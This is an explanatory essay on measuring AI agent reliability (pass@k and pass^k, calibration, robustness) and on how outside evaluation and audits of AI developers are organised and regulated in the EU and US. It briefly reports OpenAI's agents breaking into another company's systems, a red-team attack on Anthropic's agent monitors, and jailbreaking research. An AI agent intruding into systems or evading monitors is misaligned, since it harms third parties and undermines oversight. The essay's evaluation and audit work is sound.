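# Independent evaluation and standard benchmarks as measures of AI reliability

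## What reliability means and how it differs from ability

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how consistently it performs as intended, over repeated attempts and under the conditions in which people use it. Outsiders commonly judge reliability in two ways. One is independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test the system or check the developer's claims about it. The other is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that testers give to many systems to compare their results.

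Reliability matters more now that companies use AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions, such as issuing refunds or editing files, as well as answering questions. A person can ignore a bad answer after reading it, but an unattended agent has usually acted before anyone checks what it is doing.

Ability (much of the literature says "capability") is whether a system can do a task at all. A customer-service agent that has processed one refund correctly has shown this ability. Reliability concerns whether it will process the next fifty correctly and what it does when a customer words the request oddly.

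The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of reliability for AI from a 2022 international standard, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Classical reliability engineering, which long predates AI agents, expresses this as a probability. To calculate it, an engineer needs three things that the maker of a lift has: an agreed account of what counts as failure, a known distribution of the demands that the system will meet, and a stated range of operating conditions.

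In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can yet clearly define failure or fully specify operating conditions for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which leaves it unclear whether it failed. It may also encounter web pages and requests that its designers didn't list, and the software and data around it keep changing. The researchers therefore propose a set of measurements instead of a single probability, and present it as a working approach, not a new definition.

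### Counting successes: pass@k and pass^k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the agent is. Turning the randomness off does not fully solve the problem, because servers can do the arithmetic slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and this can change the output.

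Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can run ten candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is stricter, measuring the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for work like customer service, where a company can't discard the failed attempts.

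Take a single task at which an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and let it make four independent attempts. All four fail with probability 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, so pass@4 is 1 − 0.4^4, about 97%. All four succeed with probability 0.6^4, so pass^4 is about 13%. The agent and the task are the same in both calculations, and the two figures move further apart as k grows:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
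| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Which column matters depends on whether somebody can check the attempts cheaply and throw away the bad ones.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. This assumption can easily be false. An agent that keeps notes may repeat its first mistake, an attempt may leave the database changed for the next one, or an outage may make all four fail. In the extreme case, where the first result determines the other three, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 60%. Yao and colleagues start every trial of a task with the same instructions and the same database, so only the sampling of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages varies, but a deployed agent gets no such reset between attempts.

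*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) uses invented agents to illustrate a cruder error, counting unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of the code) as separate attempts. An agent submits one program, which passes 4 of its 10 tests. Counting the tests as ten attempts gives a pass@5 of about 98%. If the program passes 2 of 5 tests, also 40%, the formula gives 100%. In both cases the agent made only one attempt, and its program failed most of the tests.

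Pass^k should be calculated for each task and then averaged, because a benchmark's average score doesn't show how the tasks differ. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent always solves one and solves the other 20% of the time. Its average score is 60%. Its pass^4 is 100% on one task and 0.16% on the other, which averages to about 50%, but raising the average score to the fourth power gives 13%. Its pass@4 averages to about 80%, but calculating it from the average score gives 97%. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, using the average score makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

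Test results show how large the error can be. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single trials on retail customer-service tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives about 2%, but they measured a pass^8 of about 25%. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research, reported 22.22% on one trial of its hard tasks and 8.89% on pass^3, whereas the shortcut would give 1.1%. Both results are too old to be good evidence about current systems, but the same arithmetic still applies.

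The sound method is to compute the figure for each task and average afterwards. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For example, five attempts form ten possible pairs. If three attempts succeed, three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%.

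Some recent benchmarks report both figures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), for example, an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 analytical tasks and all three times on 31%.

### Consistency is not the same as success

On another group of 18 tasks in that benchmark, the same agent scored zero on both measures. Its best and worst results were the same, but nobody would call it reliable at those tasks. A measure of reliability therefore has to account for agents that fail every time, and researchers do this in different ways.

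*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the average success rate on single runs, and reliability by the share of tasks that succeed on every run. By this measure, an agent cannot be reliable at something it cannot do. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure consistency independently of success. For each task with success rate p, they compute (2p − 1)^2, which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

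They compare two agents that both score 60%. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so its owner can find out which tasks it fails and route them elsewhere. It gets a consistency score of 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its owner can't do this, and it gets 0.04. The comparison makes a good case for measuring consistency separately. But an agent that fails every task also gets a 1, so the consistency score means little without the success rate.

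Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving an agent's accuracy guarantees reliability only at 100%, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Below that, two agents with equal scores can still fail in quite different ways. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task has little room to be erratic. But if it handles 100 independent requests a day, it will get through a day without an error only about 37% of the time.

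### Robustness, calibration and severity

Repeating an identical task tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues draw on standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars to add three more: robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, by which they mean only that failures stay within bounds.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database may return its columns in a new order, or a search service may time out. Testers measure robustness by dividing the success rate under the changed conditions by the success rate under ordinary ones, and capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent could start failing ten tasks,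 start passing ten others and still score 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* avoids this problem by comparing results task by task.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. But calibration alone does not make failures foreseeable. An agent that gets 70 out of 100 code reviews right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does not help identify the 30 wrong reviews. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% confidence on its correct reviews and 30% on its wrong ones is less well calibrated but far more useful. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects this difference. Lower scores are better, and the first agent scores about 0.21 while the second scores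 about 0.03.

Severity is how much damage a failure does. Two file-management agents may both succeed 80% of the time, but one that occasionally deletes shared documents does more harm than one that occasionally misnames a folder. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, where a serious breach counts as 1. They then subtract the result from 1 to get a score. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99, so they leave this score out of their overall reliability average, which rare disasters would barely lower.

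Users don't always want a high score on every one of these measures. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas each time is very consistent but not very useful.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and scores them all by the same standard. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks. In each, a language model plays a customer, and the scoring program checks whether the agent leaves the shop's database in the one correct final state and gives the customer the necessary facts. The check is quick and impartial, but it can miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

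*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Running a benchmark is one kind of evaluation, and having experts spend a week trying to make a model misbehave is another.

To audit a system or an organisation is to examine it against stated claims or standards and report a conclusion. For example, an accountant checks a company's books and signs an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. An AI auditor might use benchmark scores as evidence, but might also need to check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran. Brundage and colleagues call that kind of check verification.

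### Who does the testing

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* classifies testers by their relation to the sale. The first party is the supplier, such as a manufacturer that crash-tests its own child car seats. The second party is the purchaser or user, such as a car-hire firm that tries out samples before ordering a thousand seats. A third party, such as an outside laboratory, is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. In AI, the first party is the developer, the second is a customer, such as a bank that tries a model on its own paperwork, and the third is an outside evaluator. NIST treats government separately because it enforces regulations.

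Writers on AI disagree about whether an evaluator paid by the developer counts as external. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, labels the developer's contractors "second party" and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that a consultant paid by the company may not count as external at all. In the simplest usage, an external evaluator, or third party, is any person or body outside the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's claims. This includes a laboratory that the developer hires, but how independent that laboratory is remains a separate question.

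### What the tester can see

Evaluators also differ in how much the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for these levels of access.

Black-box access lets evaluators only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect or alter the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). There are many forms of grey-box access between the two, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where evaluators can work on a model's internals through a controlled connection that does not let them copy the weights.

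Outside-the-box information concerns how a company built and runs an AI system. It includes training data, source code, internal test results, logs and what the staff know. For a used car, the equivalent is the service history and a frank talk with the previous owner. This information is separate from white-box access, not a higher level of it. Just as a buyer may have the full service history but no key, an evaluator may read a developer's internal test reports without being able to send the model any questions.

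Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. A reader who sees "white-box access" in a published evaluation therefore cannot assume that the evaluators saw the training data.

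## How external evaluation is organised and what the law requires

External evaluation of a new AI model usually begins when its developer invites evaluators to test it. The two sides agree terms, and testing takes place in the weeks before release. Until recently, the law played almost no part in this. The European Union and Illinois now have rules on outside evaluation, but these apply to the most powerful models and to dangers such as large cyber-attacks. They mostly don't cover everyday unreliability, such as an agent that mishandles refunds.

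### A pre-release evaluation, step by step

The developer and the evaluators first agree on a question narrow enough to test in a few weeks, such as "Can this model break into a small company's network without human help?" rather than "Is this model safe?" In a voluntary evaluation the developer ultimately decides the scope, because it chooses whom to invite and what to show them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes developers' safety policies, in which Anthropic provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The scope also limits what anyone can conclude from the result. A model that fails to break into the network may still be unreliable at bookkeeping.

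Next, the two sides negotiate a contract that settles what the evaluators may see, how they must protect it, who pays and what they may publish. Early contracts gave evaluators few rights. The team that became Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect the decision to release. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access, security, independence and legal protection before work starts, and suggest using standard contracts.

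The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. Evaluators usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which sends their inputs to the developer's servers and returns the outputs. The developer decides which version to supply. It may be close to the one customers will use, or it may be a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Helpful-only versions are useful because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

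A result for a checkpoint applies to the finished product only if the two behave alike. GPT-4's evaluators worked on several early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). They never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need new experiments on the final model.

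Before scoring a model, evaluators have to try to bring out the best performance, or the worst behaviour, it is capable of. This is called elicitation. A model that fails when given a bare question may succeed with clearer instructions, access to a command line and more time to reason. The evaluators choose the methods, but the developer can restrict them by capping the number of requests or forbidding fine-tuning.

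The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, contains a detailed standard for this step. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model under the conditions in which customers will use it, with the same tools. The second requirement matters most for reliability. If a developer plans to sell a model inside a coding product that can edit files, a test in a chat window doesn't show how the model will perform in that product.

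The evaluators run and score the tests themselves but depend on the developer for time and computing power. They need to read records of the failed runs, because a software bug or a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing them, running them and analysing the results.

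Two recent assessments were shorter, according to Charnock and colleagues. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Neither was an ordinary pre-release test, so the Code's figure is only a rough comparison. But at OpenAI, the evaluators were so short of time and staff that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

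Time matters particularly when measuring reliability because the evaluator must repeat each task. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks that each take an agent two hours. Running every task once takes 100 hours. Running every task eight times, enough for a basic pass^8 figure, takes 800 hours, which fits into four weeks only if the developer lets the evaluator run several attempts at once.

The developer usually reviews the evaluators' draft. The review is useful because the developer can correct mistakes and remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but it may also want to remove an embarrassing finding. The contract determines how much it can change. For assessments inside a company, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers whether the missing passages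 affect the conclusions.

The published result may be a detailed report, a summary or a single sentence saying that an evaluation took place, and sometimes nothing is published. Evaluators who find a serious problem can tell the developer and, if their contract allows, the public, but in a voluntary evaluation the developer alone decides whether to release the model.

### Who the evaluators are

Two government bodies do much of the official testing. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. Their governments set them up to test models by agreement with developers, without the power to demand access.

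Most of the specialists outside government started as non-profits. METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers or users. SecureBio studies whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio have tested models without the usual safeguards.

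Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell security testing to developers. These firms naturally hope the developers will hire them again.

The four non-profits specialise in the dangers that most worry governments and funders. None of them set out to test whether a customer-service agent handles the same refund the same way every time. Much of the public evidence on such questions comes from researchers who build benchmarks, as Yao and colleagues did, and from those who test publicly available products.

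### Testing without permission

Researchers don't need the developer's invitation to test a public product, but they need an account and must accept the terms of service, which can forbid the tests. The terms often ban "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards with carefully chosen inputs), even when the purpose is to test the safeguards.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. None offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some ran special access programmes, but the companies generally chose who could join, and applicants could wait a long time for a reply. Researchers who went ahead without approval risked losing their accounts.

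Companies that protected researchers mostly covered those who looked for traditional security flaws. A researcher who found a way into another customer's account could report it safely and might earn a reward, but generally had no such protection for showing that the model would help to write a cyber-weapon. Even the existing promises could be weak. Meta, for instance, reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

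Many reliability tests would not break a provider's rules. A researcher who asks about a refund in twenty different ways is unlikely to lose their account. The risk is greater for researchers who study how a system handles hostile users, because their inputs look like attacks. Limits on the number of requests affect both kinds of research, and a suspension halfway through a set of repeated trials can ruin the experiment.

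Researchers also face legal risk under two American laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which targets hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts ways of getting round technical locks. Klyman and colleagues point out that people have used the first against security researchers, who also had to win an exemption from the second. They add that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. But the newspaper was OpenAI's opponent in court, and they do not cite a case of an AI developer suing an academic evaluator. They have stronger evidence of suspended accounts and of researchers avoiding some subjects for fear of the consequences.

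Researchers have proposed two safe harbours, which are promises to protect people who follow certain rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would exempt vetted researchers from account suspensions and from limits that block their work. Both would cover any flaw in a general-purpose system, including unreliable answers.

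A legal safe harbour is fairly easy to defend against criminals who claim to be researchers, because it doesn't cover illegal activity and a court can examine afterwards what the person actually did. A technical safe harbour is harder to run, because the company has to decide whom to trust before the damage is done, or at least when it suspends an account. Klyman and colleagues suggest that credible outside reviewers could help with these decisions. But without a technical safe harbour, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

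In March 2024 the proposal's supporters published an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates. After seeing an early draft of the review, OpenAI had extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Anthropic later offered rewards for jailbreaks that worked across many requests in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Cohere allowed stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise. These improvements were narrow. Anthropic's scheme, for example, would not have rewarded a researcher for finding that Claude invented refund rules. In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and they urged lawmakers to require it if companies did not act.

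### What is binding and what is voluntary

The main rules and agreements differ in their legal force and in what they ask outsiders to do.

| Rule or agreement | Legal force | Role of outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Optional to sign | Test models for systemic risks before release, with two exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Test a model when the Commission appoints them |
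| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Audit each large developer's compliance every year |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Binding | No compulsory independent audit as of July 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Audit developers that have signed |

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by signing the EU Code or by other suitable methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must test its model and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, access can include the model's activations, relevant training data, earlier results and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without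 their permission, because it could use the test questions to train a later model to answer them.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already in use. The developer must foresee no materially different danger from the new model. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and the developer must know of no other difference that would add materially to the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, while a company's most capable new model will usually score too high. The developer's own benchmark results therefore help determine whether outsiders test the model. If the older model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, it need not have had an outside evaluation either.

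The second exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may proceed without an outside evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a weak safeguard because the developer makes that decision itself.

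The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. An ordinary fee does not obviously make an evaluator financially dependent, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer would find the definition much harder to meet.

Appendix 3.5 covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of such risks. An evaluator might therefore examine an agent's erratic behaviour if it could damage a power grid, but the Code gives a shop no assurance that its refund agent is reliable.

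The European Commission can also test models itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses access. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They apply whether or not the developer has signed the Code, but the Commission has no duty to test every model or to follow a fixed schedule.

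The European Commission's access to a model can go well beyond an API. The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list model weights, source code and the computers that run the model. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can temporarily keep a model off the market. Outside evaluators working under voluntary contracts have no comparable power.

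When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management and staff. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but it could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience by working with developers.

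In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits are required from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

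The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish the report and a summary. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must generally describe what kind of information it has removed and why.

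The Illinois act requires a third-party auditor to examine whether the developer has complied with the law and to assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, so the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* overstates the new duty. The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but the law does not set a minimum amount of outside testing.

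Much of the audit concerns the developer's "frontier AI framework", a document in which the company explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten subjects the document must cover, but the company writes its own commitments. If they are vague, an auditor will struggle to establish that the company has broken them.

Some evidence supports that concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Phrases such as "may consider" often made it hard to tell what a company had promised or whether it had kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so actual practice could be better or worse. Companies may tighten their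 wording before 2028, but the Illinois audit gives them a reason to promise less, because an auditor can find them in breach of any firm commitment.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and far smaller shares for the largest developers. Publishing the auditor's findings may therefore put more pressure on a company than the fine.

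California and New York require less. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state required independent audits. That comparison dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover later action on two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, which began as bills in 2025. As originally written, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

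No federal law requires equivalent audits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", and the accord is not legally enforceable. It is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because the Illinois act lets developers follow designated federal rules instead only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access are also voluntary.

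## The case for evaluators who do not work for the developer

People who favour outside evaluation often say that AI companies shouldn't mark their own homework. Brundage and colleagues develop this into a full argument for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. They claim that developers know more about their systems than anyone else, gain from favourable results, choose which tests to run and report, and can't safely publish all the evidence. Some of these claims, taken alone, support only fuller disclosure, not outside testing.

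### The argument, claim by claim

A developer knows how often its model failed in internal tests and what customers have complained about. A hospital considering the model knows almost none of this. By itself, this gap is an argument for disclosure. If the developer published its failure rates and the hospital could believe them, the hospital would have little need for an outside tester.

The hospital has reason to doubt the figures because the developer gains from good ones. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability, speed and market share while also judging whether their own systems are fit to release. This conflict can pressure safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even if nobody lies, a manager who wants to launch soon may accept a weak explanation for a failed test. This supports outside checking, because a company with a motive to shade its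 results also has a motive to shade what it discloses about them.

Developers can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which results to publish. A developer could advertise how often its agent succeeds at least once in four attempts and leave out how often it succeeds all four times. Disclosure rules could prevent much of this, for instance by requiring developers to publish both figures or announce their tests before running them. But such rules can't produce results for tests that nobody at the company thought of or wanted to run. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of repeating the company's.

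Disclosure is not enough on its own, partly because some evidence needs to stay confidential. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one. Other evidence, such as raw test logs, means little to untrained readers. Some of the evidence therefore has to go to experts who can read it in private and publish a conclusion. The argument for confidentiality is strongest for dangerous abilities and security. It is weaker for everyday reliability, because publishing a refund agent's failure rate is unlikely to endanger anyone, although the customer records behind it may be private.

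None of this settles whether the experts should work for a government or a private firm. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that concentrating oversight in one institution is risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes a different arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

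Outside evaluators would be useful even if a developer had no conflict of interest, because close-knit teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings, a habit psychologists call groupthink. Outsiders may also know things that the company's staff don't. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) makes this point about specialists, who can think of new ways to probe a system. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can find real faults, but learning how many of them the companies would have found anyway requires studies that compare inside and outside findings.

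The argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded a think tank called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that even if AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, it should get the outside scrutiny that normal technologies get. In an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire safety.

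The point about incentives applies to advocates of independent evaluation as well as to developers, though this doesn't make their argument wrong. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and AVERI's funders include an insurer that would use audits to check whether companies follow its standards.

### What other industries do

Advocates rely heavily on comparisons with older industries. For example, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". Brundage and colleagues look at several industries, three of which are most relevant here.

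| Industry | What the outsider does | What gives the findings force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial audit | Examines private records and gives an opinion on the published accounts | Investors rely on the opinion, and an oversight board can discipline the auditor |
| Product testing | Tests products and, for riskier goods in the EU, reviews their design | Retailers and insurers want proof of testing, and regulators can order recalls |
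| Aviation | Approves new designs before they enter service | The regulator can withhold approval |

In all three cases, someone other than the tester acts on the result. Manufacturers pay the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to certify their goods because buyers and retailers value its mark, which appears on 22 billion products a year. AI evaluators who test models at the developer's invitation mostly lack this kind of backing.

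Independence has also failed in these industries. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk, and the firm could also have been auditing work it had helped to design.

The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees carry out many checks on its behalf, and the company eventually certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must be genuinely separate from the company. The surveys are good evidence of how the pressure works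 but weaker evidence that self-certification usually fails, because commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record even though manufacturers do some of the checking.

AI differs from company accounts and batteries in several ways that weaken the comparison, starting with how quickly it can change. An accountant audits a year that has already ended, and a laboratory tests the same battery design that shops sell. An AI developer can alter a model's training, instructions or tools the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state which version and conditions each audit covers, that the audit lapse when these change, and that automatic monitoring continue between full reviews. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

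Accountants also have detailed rules to check a company against. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers such things as disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping an evaluator's pay independent of the result. Brundage, whose colleagues helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". Auditors who follow it can state the terms they worked under, but two of them could still disagree about whether the same agent was reliable enough.

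Qualified evaluators are scarce. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Kahn notes that the companies that need auditing often hire away the best candidates. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. Such teams would use the available experts better, but a large increase in audits would still require training more experts.

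### Who audits the auditors

An evaluator that isn't part of the developer may still depend on it, and if money can bias a developer's judgement, it can bias an evaluator's too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted developers "to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

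To reduce this dependence, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between developers and auditors, and that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client as the danger level, but there are so few leading AI developers that an AI auditor might struggle to stay below it.

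A more radical remedy is to stop the developer from paying the auditor directly. Insurers could pay instead, and they have a good reason to want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Alternatively, a regulator could pay auditors from a fund that all developers contribute to. Siegel-Singh favours pooled funding from companies and governments, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

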